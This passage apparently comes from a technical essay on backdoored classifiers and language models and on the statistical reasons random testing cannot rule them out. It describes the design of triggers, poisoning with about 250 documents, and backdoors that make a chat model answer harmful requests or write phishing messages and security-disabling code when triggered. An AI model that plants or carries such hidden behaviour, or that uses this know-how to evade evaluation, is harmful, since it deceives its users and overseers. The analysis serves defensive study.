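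A low κ helps the attackers Tang and colleagues considered, because a backdoored model is harder to tell from a clean one when triggered inputs resemble ordinary ones. ImpNet instead uses a trigger that ordinary inputs practically never contain. Attackers who worry about someone inspecting the model may therefore accept a more common trigger than attackers who worry only about random tests.

In the idealised version of the theory, a backdoored model differs from a clean one only on triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues add two complications from real models. *Robust inputs* contain a slightly altered trigger that still activates the backdoor. *Side-effect inputs* contain no trigger, but planting the backdoor has changed the model's output on them anyway. Robust inputs make accidental activation more likely because the exact trigger is no longer required. Side-effect inputs change f, usually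 for the worse, though a changed output can be right where the clean model was wrong.

### Reliable activation and accidental activation

Matsuoka says the attacker wants three things: success whenever the trigger is present, normal behaviour when it is absent, and as few accidental activations as possible. These aims conflict when the trigger is a physical object, because its appearance changes with distance, angle and light. Gu and colleagues allowed for distance by scaling the trigger to the size of each sign in the training images, but they could not correct for angle because they had no data on it. Training the backdoor to tolerate more variation makes it more dependable, but also makes it respond to more things that merely look like the trigger.

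The numbers in this comparison of two blue-square backdoors are invented. The strict version responds only to one shade and size of square, seen head-on. Its τ is 1 in 10 million, but it acts on only 30 per cent of the frames that show the attacker's sticker. The tolerant version responds to any small bluish patch and acts on 95 per cent of those frames. But councils put blue inventory labels on some signs and teenagers put stickers on others, so its τ is 1 in 20,000.

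In a million test frames, the tolerant version produces about 48 extra wrong labels. The engineers already expect about 1,000, give or take 32, so the total is unlikely to alarm them. They are more likely to discover the backdoor by looking at the misclassified images, which will include dozens of stop signs labelled "speed limit 80", all with something blue on them.

Attackers can narrow a trigger by adding inputs that almost match it, with correct labels, to the training data. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor for language models that needs two phrases, one in the operator's standing instructions and one in the user's message. Its designers trained the model to behave normally when only one phrase was present. Reese and colleagues also report that the same kind of training can make an object detector respond only to one specific patch. If the trigger is a sticker on a road sign,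 narrowing it this way is likely to make it fail more often in poor light.

The conflict nearly disappears when the attacker can send the trigger as data. Someone who pastes text into a chat window delivers the same characters every time, so a long random string can have a negligible τ and still work reliably. ImpNet activated on 100 per cent of triggered inputs. Digital triggers can still be damaged in transit, and Clifford and colleagues concede that JPEG compression or added random noise could disable their image trigger. They suggest building in redundancy, as in a QR code, which still scans when part of it is dirty. This would use some of the 300 bits, but the attacker has more than enough.

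A rare trigger is no use to an attacker who wants other people to activate the backdoor unknowingly. If the attacker wants the model to give bad advice to anyone who asks about a certain company, for example, τ is the share of ordinary users' messages that mention that company. Random testing has a fair chance of finding such a backdoor if the testers draw enough messages and can recognise bad advice.

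### Ordinary accuracy in BadNets

Gu and colleagues imagined a user who pays a contractor to train a model. The user specifies the model's architecture, tests the finished model on pictures the contractor has never seen, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed target. The contractor can do anything during training, including adding poisoned pictures.

For the traffic-sign experiment, they used a collection of 8,612 pictures of American signs in three classes. They trained a clean model and one backdoored model for each of the three marks, with these results in per cent:

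| | Clean model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Accuracy on speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Accuracy on warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average accuracy without a trigger | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Marked stop signs labelled as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues concluded that the backdoored models would pass a validation test, and the average scores support this. The flower model's average was slightly higher than the clean model's. On speed-limit signs, however, the bomb model scored 12 percentage points below the clean model, and the other two scored 5.4 and 3.6 points below it. All three did better than the clean model on warning signs. A user who set a target for each class might have rejected the bomb model. But Gu and colleagues trained only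 one model for each mark, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between training runs.

The digit models showed much smaller side effects. The clean model read 99.5 per cent of digits correctly. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored versions, one for every way of turning one digit into another. On ordinary digits, their error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean model's, and sometimes slightly lower. On digits with the bright pixel, every version gave the attacker's answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

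Making a backdoor stronger can also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In the digit experiment, a larger share of poisoned pictures made the backdoor more dependable but increased errors on ordinary digits. Gu and colleagues found the same trade-off after retraining a backdoored American model to recognise Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained model's accuracy was 61.6 per cent on signs marked with the yellow square and 74.9 per cent on unmarked signs, compared with a clean model's 72.7 per cent on unmarked signs. They then amplified the parts of the network that responded to the square. The strongest amplification they tried reduced accuracy to 30.8 per cent on marked signs, but also to 59.4 per cent on unmarked ones, a drop that a user who knew what a clean model could achieve would notice.

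Later attacks mostly caused a smaller loss of accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Clifford and colleagues collected results from earlier papers and expressed this loss as a percentage of the clean model's accuracy. For images, the average loss ranged from 2.4 per cent for BadNets to slightly below zero, meaning a small gain. One attack that adds a separate small network to detect the trigger lost at most 0.1 per cent. ImpNet lost nothing, because its added code changes the output only when it finds the trigger.

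In text models, backdoors triggered by inserted characters, words or sentences lowered performance on inputs without the trigger by 0.5 per cent on average. The drop was 0.9 per cent when the trigger was a particular sentence structure and 2.3 per cent when it was a particular writing style. One would expect this order if triggers that resemble ordinary writing also affect some ordinary writing. Clifford and colleagues warn that the papers used different models and datasets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

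### Ordinary behaviour in language models

If side effects grow with the share of poisoned data, they should be small for a backdoor that needs only a tiny share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found how small the share can be in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

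With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data, or about 1 token in 620,000. To judge success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured how unpredictable the continuations were. Without the trigger the text remained coherent. This check is coarse, because a model can write coherent text and still have become slightly worse at arithmetic.

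They checked this more closely in experiments with existing models. In one, they continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. Besides the activation rate, they measured *clean accuracy*, the share of untriggered passages in which the model did not switch, and *near-trigger accuracy*, the same share for passages that contained a similar but different phrase. Near-trigger accuracy directly measures the precision an attacker wants, at least for the similar phrases the experimenters chose. The poisoning did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy or near-trigger accuracy.

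In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to answer harmful requests only if the trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, the training data also contained a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so the model learned both when to comply and when to refuse. Clean and near-trigger accuracy remained high, and the model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without the poison. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the activation rate.

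Some of these backdoors may disappear before the model reaches its users. When Souly and colleagues kept training the language-switching model on clean text, its activation rate slowly declined. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training persist through the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Their largest model was also small by current standards, and switching language or producing gibberish is simple to learn.

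In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in more recent open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They used four triggers: a rare word, a sentence structure, a context such as a date, and a phrase in the instructions given to the model. In their main experiment, on a model with 3 billion parameters, they ran 300 prompts with and without each trigger. The sentence structure activated its backdoor 98 per cent of the time, and the other three triggers activated theirs practically always.

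The activation rate depended on what the attacker wanted the model to do. With the rare word as the trigger, the model reliably produced a phishing message or code that silently disabled a security check. When the aim was to promote a brand in conversations about technology, without any fixed wording, the backdoor activated on only 44 per cent of triggered prompts. The rate also depended slightly on the prompts, and for the rare word it dropped to 97 per cent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

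Wen and colleagues describe their models' accuracy on clean inputs as near-perfect. This fits their training, which paired every prompt without a trigger with a natural response. But "near-perfect" could still mean a loss of a few tenths of a per cent, which is very hard to measure.

### How many inputs it takes to notice a side effect

Suppose a clean model classifies 98.0 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly and planting a backdoor reduces this to 97.8 per cent. A tester has both models and runs each on its own random sample. The tester will report a difference if one this large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss. For true accuracies p1 and p2, the number of inputs needed per model is approximately

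n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The difference in accuracy is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the required sample size.

| Clean model | Backdoored model | Inputs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 98.0% | 97.0% | about 3,800 |
| 98.0% | 97.5% | about 14,000 |
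| 98.0% | 97.8% | about 80,000 |
| 98.0% | 97.9% | about 315,000 |

Few test sets are large enough to detect the smaller differences. The largest side effect that Gu and colleagues saw on digits was an increase in errors from about 0.5 to 0.67 per cent. Establishing it would take over 30,000 pictures per model, but the standard test set for those digits holds 10,000. Detecting the bomb model's 12-point loss on speed-limit signs would take about 155 of those signs per model, whereas detecting its overall loss of 2.9 points would take about 1,900 signs from all classes. Breaking results down by class helps much more when the side effects fall mainly on one class than when they are spread thinly, and comparing more classes produces more false alarms.

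Running both models on the same inputs also helps, because the tester can then ignore every input on which both are right or both are wrong. In the best case, the models differ only through the backdoor's side effects, and about 4,000 shared inputs are enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent. Two models from separate training runs usually differ on more inputs. If exactly one of them is right on 2 per cent of inputs, the tester needs about 39,000 shared inputs to detect the same drop.

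All these comparisons require a model trained in the same way but without the poisoned data. Researchers have one because they plant the backdoor themselves. A carmaker that buys or downloads a classifier usually has only the model it received. It can check the model's accuracy against a target, as the user in BadNets does, but a backdoored model with 97.8 per cent accuracy would easily meet a target of 95 per cent.

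The carmaker could instead try to predict what accuracy a clean model would have had. If it knew that figure was 98.0 per cent, it would need about 40,000 test inputs to detect the loss. But to learn the figure, it would have to train clean models itself, using trustworthy data and the supplier's exact method. Even then, the models would differ a little because training involves random choices. If the accuracy of clean models typically varies by 0.2 percentage points between runs, a clean model could easily score 97.8 per cent, and the carmaker could not tell whether a backdoor caused the difference, however many more inputs it tested.

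## Why a measured failure rate does not bound failure under attack

Suppose the carmaker's classifier has done well in its tests, and nothing about its accuracy made anyone suspect a backdoor. The carmaker would like to treat the measured failure rate as an upper limit on how often the classifier will fail on the road, including on roads where somebody has put up stickers. The case against doing so rests on four premises:

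1. Testers draw their inputs from the operational profile P, so the results bound the probability of failure on demand (pfd) under P and under no other distribution.
2. Triggered inputs add τ × a to that pfd. If the trigger probability τ is small enough they add almost nothing, even when the backdoor acts nearly every time.
3. An attacker who knows the trigger decides how often triggered inputs arrive in service. Their share of all inputs, q, can therefore be far larger than τ.
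4. The testers would have obtained the same results whatever q turns out to be.

A single test record is therefore compatible with almost any failure rate under attack, from about the measured rate to about the activation rate a.

Reliability engineers state the assumption behind the first premise. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume that each observation comes from "a stable operational profile" and from one fixed set of conditions, such as dry daytime driving through city junctions at 10 to 15 metres per second. Their illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions made by a safety monitor under one such set of conditions. Four were wrong, a rate of 8 in 100,000. An attacker can put a sticker on a sign without changing the speed, light or weather, so fixing those conditions does not rule out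 an attack.

### The failure rate with an attacker present

With no attacker, the system has its ordinary pfd of (1 − τ) × f + τ × a, as for the stickered stop sign. Now let an attacker choose a share q of the inputs in service, all of them triggered, while the rest still follow P. An input comes from the attacker with probability q and then fails at the rate a. Otherwise it fails at the ordinary rate:

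pfd under attack = (1 − q) × (ordinary pfd) + q × a

Suppose a system has an ordinary pfd of 1 in a million and a backdoor that acts on 95 per cent of triggered inputs, and an attacker supplies 1 input in 10,000. The formula gives 0.9999 × 10^-6 + 10^-4 × 0.95, or about 9.6 × 10^-5, which is some 96 times the measured rate.

| Attack share q | pfd under attack | Multiple of the ordinary pfd |
|---|---|---|
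| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00000195 | about 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000096 | about 96 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0095 | about 9,500 |
| every input | 0.95 | 950,000 |

Making the system more reliable in ordinary use barely lowers its failure rate under the attack. With q at 1 in 10,000, halving the ordinary pfd would lower that rate by 0.5 per cent, and demonstrating the improvement would take 6 million clean tests instead of 3 million.

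The same attack is hard to detect in the overall failure rate of a less reliable system. Without the attack, the traffic-sign classifier mislabels 1 frame in 1,000, and with q at 1 in 10,000 its failure rate rises only to about 1.1 in 1,000. That rate is an average over every frame from the fleet's cameras, and on the frames that show the stickered sign, the classifier is wrong 95% of the time.

The activation rate is probably higher under attack than in ordinary use, because an attacker can choose a clean sticker and a well-lit sign.

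### How far a change of inputs can raise the failure rate

There is a general limit on how much the failure rate can rise when the inputs change from P to another distribution Q. Let M be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), so that no input becomes more than M times as common as it was. Then

Q(F) = the sum over x in F of [Q(x) / P(x)] × P(x) ≤ M × P(F)

where F is the failure region. (For a continuous input space, M is the largest ratio of the two densities.)

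The classifier blinded by low sun reached this bound. The affected frames were a hundred times as common on the coast road as in the city, so M is 100, and the pfd also rose a hundredfold because every failure fell among those frames. Someone who plants a backdoor deliberately makes the failures fall among the inputs that will become more common.

In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) studied how the mix of demands affects the upper bound on a nuclear protection system's probability of failure per demand (pfd). These systems have to respond to several kinds of plant incident. Testers at Sizewell B, for example, ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed pfd of 1 in 1,000. If the incidents later occur in different proportions from the tests, the upper bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of new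 to tested frequency. If engineers estimate that one kind of incident makes up 1 in a million demands, but it might really make up 1 in 10,000, the bound can rise about a hundredfold.

They also showed that extra tests can offset uncertainty about how common each class of demand is. In their numerical example, 3,000 clean tests spread over five classes bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, but only six of the tests belong to the rarest class. If that class could be 10 percentage points more common than expected, the exact bound rises to 40 in 1,000. Running 300 extra tests on that class alone lowers the bound to 2.2 in 1,000, and running 300 extra tests on every class restores it to 1 in 1,000.

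This remedy takes little effort for any class of input that testers can name. With one blue square sticker and a few photographs, the engineers would almost certainly see the classifier fail, but they don't run that test because they don't know that blue squares matter.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting old results class by class, which has the same limitation. The method has no results to reweight for a class without test cases, and the model omits any class that nobody thought of.

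For inputs the attacker supplies, M is easy to calculate. Suppose they are distributed like the triggered inputs that occur by chance, which means that the attacker draws from P restricted to the trigger set T. Each input x in T then has probability P(x)/τ instead of P(x), so M = 1/τ. After n tests without a failure, the zero-failure bound puts P(F) below about 3/n, and therefore

failure rate on the attacker's inputs ≤ 3 / (n × τ)

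With τ at 1 in 10 million and a million clean tests, the upper bound on the probability that the backdoor acts on a triggered input is 30. No probability exceeds 1, so the tests establish nothing about the attacker's inputs. The bound falls below 1 only after more than 3/τ clean tests, which is 30 million here. Showing that the backdoor acts on fewer than 10 per cent of triggered inputs would take 300 million.

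A test campaign of 3/τ inputs contains three triggered inputs on average and has a 5 per cent chance of containing none. Bishop and Povyakalo arrived at the same threshold for their worst class of demand. Their simplified formula gives a usable figure at 95 per cent confidence once that class has had about 3 tests, or at 99 per cent once it has had about 5.

No other choice by the attacker gives a smaller M. The probabilities of the inputs in T add up to τ under P and to 1 under attack, so at least one of those inputs must become at least 1/τ times as common. An attacker who uploads the same image every time makes M larger, because that image is rarer under P than T as a whole.

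If τ is zero, M is infinite and no number of tests is enough. This happens when testers use this year's logs to test a model whose backdoor activates on dates from next year onwards.

### Two models with the same test record

A tester receives one of two classifiers, without knowing which. The two give the same output on every input outside T. One is clean and labels triggered stop signs correctly. The other has a backdoor with an activation rate of 1, and its trigger appears by chance in one input in a trillion (τ = 10^-12). The tester runs ten million tests on inputs drawn from P, and all of them succeed. This should barely change the tester's belief about which classifier it is, because the chance that any of the test inputs contained the trigger was about 1 in 100,000.

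To keep the sum simple, suppose neither model fails on any input outside T. The clean model is then certain to pass n tests, and the backdoored one passes with probability (1 − τ)^n. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a backdoor after the tests = odds before × (1 − τ)^n

After ten million tests, n × τ is 0.00001, so the odds of a backdoor fall by about one part in 100,000. A tester who initially put the probability at 1 per cent should lower it to 0.99999 per cent. Halving the odds takes 0.693/τ tests, or about 7 × 10^11, which would take 22 years at a thousand tests a second.

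| Trigger probability τ | Clean tests before the bound on a drops below 1 | Clean tests that halve the odds of a backdoor | Odds after ten million clean tests, as a share of the original odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6,900 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 6.9 million | 37% |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 690 billion | 99.999% |

Ordinary failures do not help the tester tell a backdoored model from a clean one, because both models fail in the same ways. For example, both are equally likely to mislabel a muddy sign.

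*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves when an attacker can create such a pair of models, as the thought experiment requires, by poisoning training data. A successful attack exists if and only if the model class's "memorization capacity" is above zero. This capacity is roughly the class's spare room to learn arbitrary labels for inputs that never occur in ordinary use while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. In practice, planting a backdoor usually changes a few other outputs too, but those changes are of little use to a tester who doesn't have the clean model for comparison.

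*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a pair of models. The attacker replaces a function with another that must differ from it on the trigger, but may differ on at most a small share of inputs drawn from a given distribution. The defender sees the full description of one of the two functions, together with one input, and has to judge whether that input is the trigger. Christiano and colleagues choose the trigger at random, unlike the attacker who picks a blue square for a stop sign, because an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor.

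A tester might hope to get round the problem with a better statistical formula. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that no formula can do so if the tester only samples from P and observes outputs. The proof compares two models that behave identically except on triggered inputs. In the symbols used here, and with ordinary failures left out, any estimate of the failure rate in service has an expected error of at least

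(q × a / 4) × (1 − τ)^n

for one of the two models. For q = 10^-4, a = 0.95, τ = 10^-12 and ten million tests, this comes to about 2.4 × 10^-5, or 24 times the ordinary pfd in the first example. The true limit is about twice as high. The two models' failure rates differ by 9.5 × 10^-5, and a tester who cannot tell them apart can do no better than guess the midpoint, which is wrong by half of that either way.

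Srivastava does not assume malice. In one of the paper's examples, a car's makers test it mostly on clear roads, but its owner drives only in snow. The mathematics is the same as for a backdoor, but the makers know about snow and can test the car in it.

### Testability

*On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) gave a general version of the calculation for the two classifiers two decades before BadNets. It defines a program's *testability* as the probability that a test will expose a fault, given that the program has one. Testability depends on the program, the distribution of test inputs and the checker. If a backdoor is a model's only fault and the checker notices every failure, the model's testability under P is τ × a.

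Let p be the probability, before testing, that the program is free of faults, and t its testability. After n tests without a failure,

probability that the program is fault-free = p / [p + (1 − t)^n × (1 − p)]

Suppose the prior probability p that a program is fault-free is 0.1, and the probability t that a test triggers the fault in a faulty program is 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 passed tests, the probability that the program is fault-free rises only to 0.11, because about 90% of faulty programs would also pass. For smaller values of t, it rises even less.

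A program can pass tests at a 95 per cent confidence level and still have a much lower chance of being sound. Bertolino and Strigini showed this with an example of 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect, and tests that a faulty program fails with 95 per cent probability. About 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs pass, along with the 200 perfect ones, so a program that passes has only a 29 per cent chance of being perfect.

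Even a correct calculation needs a value for t, and they knew of no trustworthy way to measure it. One method is to insert artificial faults into a program and count how many the tests expose, but they considered this unreliable for complex software because nobody knows whether the artificial faults resemble real ones. This problem is worse for a backdoor, because the attacker chooses the trigger and can make t as small as the means of delivery allows.

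They advised developers to test on inputs that expose faults more often than ordinary operation does, so that a program can be easy to test and still reliable in use. They called it unrealistic to plan for this while writing the program, because a developer would have to insert only faults that particular test inputs reveal. An attacker does almost the reverse, inserting a fault that the usual test inputs will not reveal but that inputs in service can activate.

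An experiment on language models shows how low testability can be in practice. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned six openly available models to print malicious strings in response to requests such as "show my login credentials". They then sent each model 20 everyday prompts, such as asking for a joke or how to make coffee, and repeated each prompt up to ten times. Only 1 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model exposed a backdoor, although four in five of the fine-tuning examples had been malicious. Hasan and Hossain deliberately chose prompts unrelated to the triggers and repeated the same few, so their result is not an estimate of τ for real users. It does show that a heavily poisoned model can answer ordinary questions without exposing its backdoor.

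### What the tests do bound

After n tests without a failure, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that

(1 − τ) × f + τ × a ≤ 3/n

Neither term can be negative, so each is at most 3/n. When τ is tiny, 1 − τ is almost 1, so the first term is almost equal to f, the failure rate on inputs without the trigger. The second term is the product τ × a. Three million clean tests put both terms below about 1 in a million.

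The product τ × a can be small because the trigger rarely appears or because it rarely works. Suppose one model's trigger appears in every tenth input but activates the backdoor only once in 10 million appearances, while another model's trigger appears once in 100 million inputs and always works. In both cases τ × a is 10^-8, so random testing cannot distinguish the two models. Yet an attacker could make the second model fail at will and could do almost nothing with the first.

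Without an attacker, this difference has no practical importance, because the backdoor can act only by accident, at a rate of τ × a. If a fleet processes a billion inputs a day with an ordinary pfd of 1 in a million, it has about 1,000 failures a day. A backdoor with τ × a at 10^-12 would add one more every two and three-quarter years, so the fleet's owner would be right to spend the repair budget on something else.

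Bertolino and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary faults when they considered the failure rate to expect from a program that has passed its tests. A fault with high testability adds little to this rate because the program would probably have failed a test, and one with very low testability adds little because it hardly ever causes a failure in use. The worst faults have a testability in between, which is about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for a program that has passed 1,000 tests and had a 10 per cent prior chance of being perfect.

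Under attack, low testability is no longer safe. A backdoor that survives testing causes failures on a share q × a of inputs, however small τ is. A smaller τ only makes the backdoor more likely to survive, so the ideal testability for the attacker is zero.

### Years of service without a failure

Someone may object that if a million cars have used the classifier for ten years without a serious error, the carmaker should trust it more in every respect and worry less about backdoors.

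Experience of safe operation supports trust in ordinary use. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) models a vehicle's mishaps as independent events with the same probability on every demand, such as a single trip. Under this model, each safe trip is evidence about the next. But if a sticker on a road sign triggers a planted backdoor, a trip past that sign has a different probability of a mishap from the trips before it, so those trips provide little evidence about it.

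The objection can take another form. A system might have a good record because it has no dangerous fault at all, and in that case it will cope with any inputs. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, separated this possibility from a merely low failure rate:

chance of surviving n demands = chance of perfection + chance that the program is faulty but survives all n

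A perfect classifier would solve the carmaker's problem, because an empty failure region has probability zero under every distribution, including one that an attacker chooses. The carmaker's classifier mislabels muddy signs, so it is not perfect, but the carmaker could make the narrower claim that it contains no backdoor. Bertolino and Strigini thought that claims limited to one kind of failure could be plausible if a formal proof excluded that kind, or if the program was extremely simple, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. An image classifier is not that simple.

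Failure-free service makes the absence of a backdoor more probable, but only as much as the twin-model formula allows. Bertolino and Strigini considered, among other cases, a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years, or 3 billion trips in total. If a trigger appears by chance on one trip in a billion and always activates the backdoor, 3 billion safe trips cut the odds of a backdoor by about 95 per cent. If it appears on one trip in a trillion, the same trips cut the odds by 0.3 per cent.

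The calculation assumes that nobody used the backdoor during those years. If attackers who knew the trigger had been putting up stickers, the classifier would have failed. The clean record is therefore good evidence that no such attack took place, but poor evidence that none will, because someone who has planted a backdoor can easily wait years to use it. Littlewood and colleagues observed that a system might run indefinitely without a security breach if nobody attacks it, whereas reliability theory usually treats a system as exposed to accidental failure whenever it is in use.

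A good record also suggests that the supplier is competent, which is a reason to expect fewer accidental faults. It is much weaker evidence against planted faults, because a dishonest supplier also needs the model to work well or no one will install it.

### Rare attacks and expected loss

A more practical objection is that, even if all of this is true, attacks are rare. Few people want to sabotage road signs, so the expected loss is small whatever the classifier does with blue squares.

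This could well be true. The rate of failures to expect from attacks is

(probability that the model has a backdoor) × q × a

If the carmaker puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 per cent, with q at 1 in 10,000 and a at 0.95, the possible backdoor adds 9.5 × 10^-7 to the expected pfd. For a system with an ordinary pfd of 1 in a million, this would roughly double the expected number of failures, which many operators would accept. With q at 1 in a billion, the addition would be negligible.

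The argument needs a value for q, which reliability tests do not measure. The testers chose every input themselves or drew it from logs of ordinary driving, so their results would have been the same whether there were no attackers or thousands. Attacks may be rare, but showing that requires evidence about the people who might carry them out, which the million clean frames do not provide.

A small q does not guarantee a small loss either, because some failures do more damage than others. Ordinary failures occur by chance on both empty and busy roads, while an attacker can pick the junction and the hour. Suppose ordinary failures have a pfd of 1 in a million, q is 1 in 100 million, the model certainly has the backdoor, and each failure the attacker causes does a thousand times as much damage as an average one. The attacker's failures are then about a hundredth as common as the ordinary ones,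 but they cause 9.5 times as much damage in total.

The value of q can also change. It depends on who knows the trigger, what they stand to gain and how easily they can deliver it, and the first successful attack may change all three. Littlewood and colleagues argued that an owner who wants the probability of a breach over a system's lifetime needs one model of how breaches depend on attackers' effort and another of how much effort attackers make over time. They studied only the first, partly because the second is hard to learn about and varies with the application and its surroundings. An operator who relies on attacks being rare needs the second model, and would have to build it from something other than a reliability test, perhaps by treating attacks as another kind of input with its own frequency.

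## Whether attacks can be included in an operational profile

An attacker's sticker reaches the classifier as part of a camera frame, just as rain and low sun do. The carmaker could therefore treat attacks as one more kind of input and add them to the operational profile. If an attacker supplies a share q of the frames, the input distribution under attack is

Q = (1 − q) × P + q × (distribution of the attacker's frames)

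In practice, testers know neither q nor the attacker's choices. If they did, they could draw inputs from Q and apply the zero-failure bound as before. With q at 1 in 10,000, a test of 100,000 frames would contain about ten stickered stop signs, and the testers would almost certainly see the backdoor act. In 1993 Littlewood and colleagues examined how much of reliability theory still works when some inputs come from attackers.

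### Effort in place of time

At the time, buyers compared the security of computer systems by grades such as those in the Orange Book, a US Department of Defense standard. The grades mainly reflected the safeguards that developers had built in. Littlewood and colleagues objected that a higher grade did not show that a system would suffer fewer breaches in service. They wanted figures for security in operation, and looked for a counterpart to each concept in reliability engineering:

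| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| all inputs the system could receive | the same, including inputs from attacks |
| environment of use | normal use, plus the attackers and their behaviour |
| fault | vulnerability |
| failure | breach |
| time to the next failure | effort to the next breach |

A breach is any event in which the system violates a security requirement, even one that was never written down. Attacks include tapping a line, bribing an operator and tampering with a design before the system is built.

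Time was the hardest concept to carry over from reliability to security, because running a system for hours doesn't test its security if nobody is attacking it. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with attackers' effort, which combines money, hours of work, skill and experience. Effort includes work done elsewhere, such as practising on another copy of the system. It also includes bribes, whose size affects the chance of success even though paying them takes no time.

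If E is the effort an attacker will need for the next breach, the *security function* gives the probability that the system withstands an effort of e:

R(e) = P(E > e)

Suppose a lock has 10,000 possible codes and an attacker tries them in random order without repeating any. The probability that the lock withstands e attempts is R(e) = 1 − e/10,000, so it has an even chance of withstanding 5,000. The attacker's first attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but after 9,000 failures the next has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Failed attempts therefore help the attacker, who could even sell the list of rejected codes. In contrast, a failure-free test of software doesn't make the next input more likely to cause a failure.

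Most attacks are less orderly. An attacker who starts with the most promising idea will find that each further hour of work is less likely to succeed, while an attacker who learns from failures will find the opposite. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two tendencies might roughly cancel. The chance of a breach per unit of effort would then be a constant, λ, and

R(e) = exp(−λ × e)

This is the survival formula for a program with a constant failure rate, with effort in place of hours. They did not claim that it was true, and noted that R(e) might never fall to zero, since some systems may withstand unlimited effort. They were also uneasy that the formula counts only total effort, which makes a thousand people who each spend an hour as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours.

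Effort is a useful measure when the attacker has to search for something. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller that receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels and takes a majority vote. An attacker must break two channels to forge a reading. If all three channels use the same key, searching a fifth of the possible keys gives the attacker a 20 per cent chance of success. With separate keys, reaching the same chance takes more than three times as much work. The designer can work this out without knowing how many attackers there are or when they will try.

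### Why planted faults do not fit the model

A planted fault that someone activates on purpose is perhaps the hardest case for Littlewood and colleagues. The attacker has spent almost all the effort before the system enters service. For the stop-sign classifier, the security function depends almost entirely on who is attacking. Someone who knows about the blue square needs only one sticker to have a 95 per cent chance of making the classifier mislabel the next frame. Someone who doesn't know about it may try different stickers for years. The text trigger in ImpNet had about 4.8 million possible combinations, so a stranger who knew its style would need some 2.4 million guesses for an even chance of finding it. An average over all attackers would mostly describe the strangers, but the carmaker has to fear the attackers who know the trigger. Adding up the attackers' effort doesn't help either,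 because a minute's work by the person who planted the backdoor can achieve more than all the strangers' work combined.

Littlewood and colleagues left malicious faults out of the rest of their analysis and considered only deliberate attacks on weaknesses that developers had introduced by accident or had knowingly accepted for a legitimate reason such as speed. For malicious faults, they suggested estimating the probability that the system contains none when development ends, which they saw as a measure of how secure the development process was. Evidence for this probability would have to come from the people and tools involved in development, including compilers, rather than from the system's behaviour in service.

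Gashi and colleagues did a calculation of this kind for the motor controller. They supposed that several manufacturers sell encryption components and that some of the products contain a fatal flaw known to an attacker. If one of five products is flawed and the designer uses a single product for all three channels, the attacker has a 1 in 5 chance of being able to forge readings. If the designer buys three different products, at most one channel is flawed and the majority vote defeats the forgery. But the chance that the attacker can read at least one channel rises from 1 in 5 to 3 in 5.

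They calculated whether an attacker would have the means to cause harm, and left when the attacker would strike to people who study attackers' intentions. Safety engineers do something similar when they estimate the probability of a hazardous condition instead of an accident. A carmaker could likewise buy three classifiers and take a majority vote, but the protection depends on the backdoors being separate. If all three suppliers trained on the same poisoned public dataset, a single sticker might fool all three models. The calculation also requires knowing the number of flawed products, which a buyer would have to guess.

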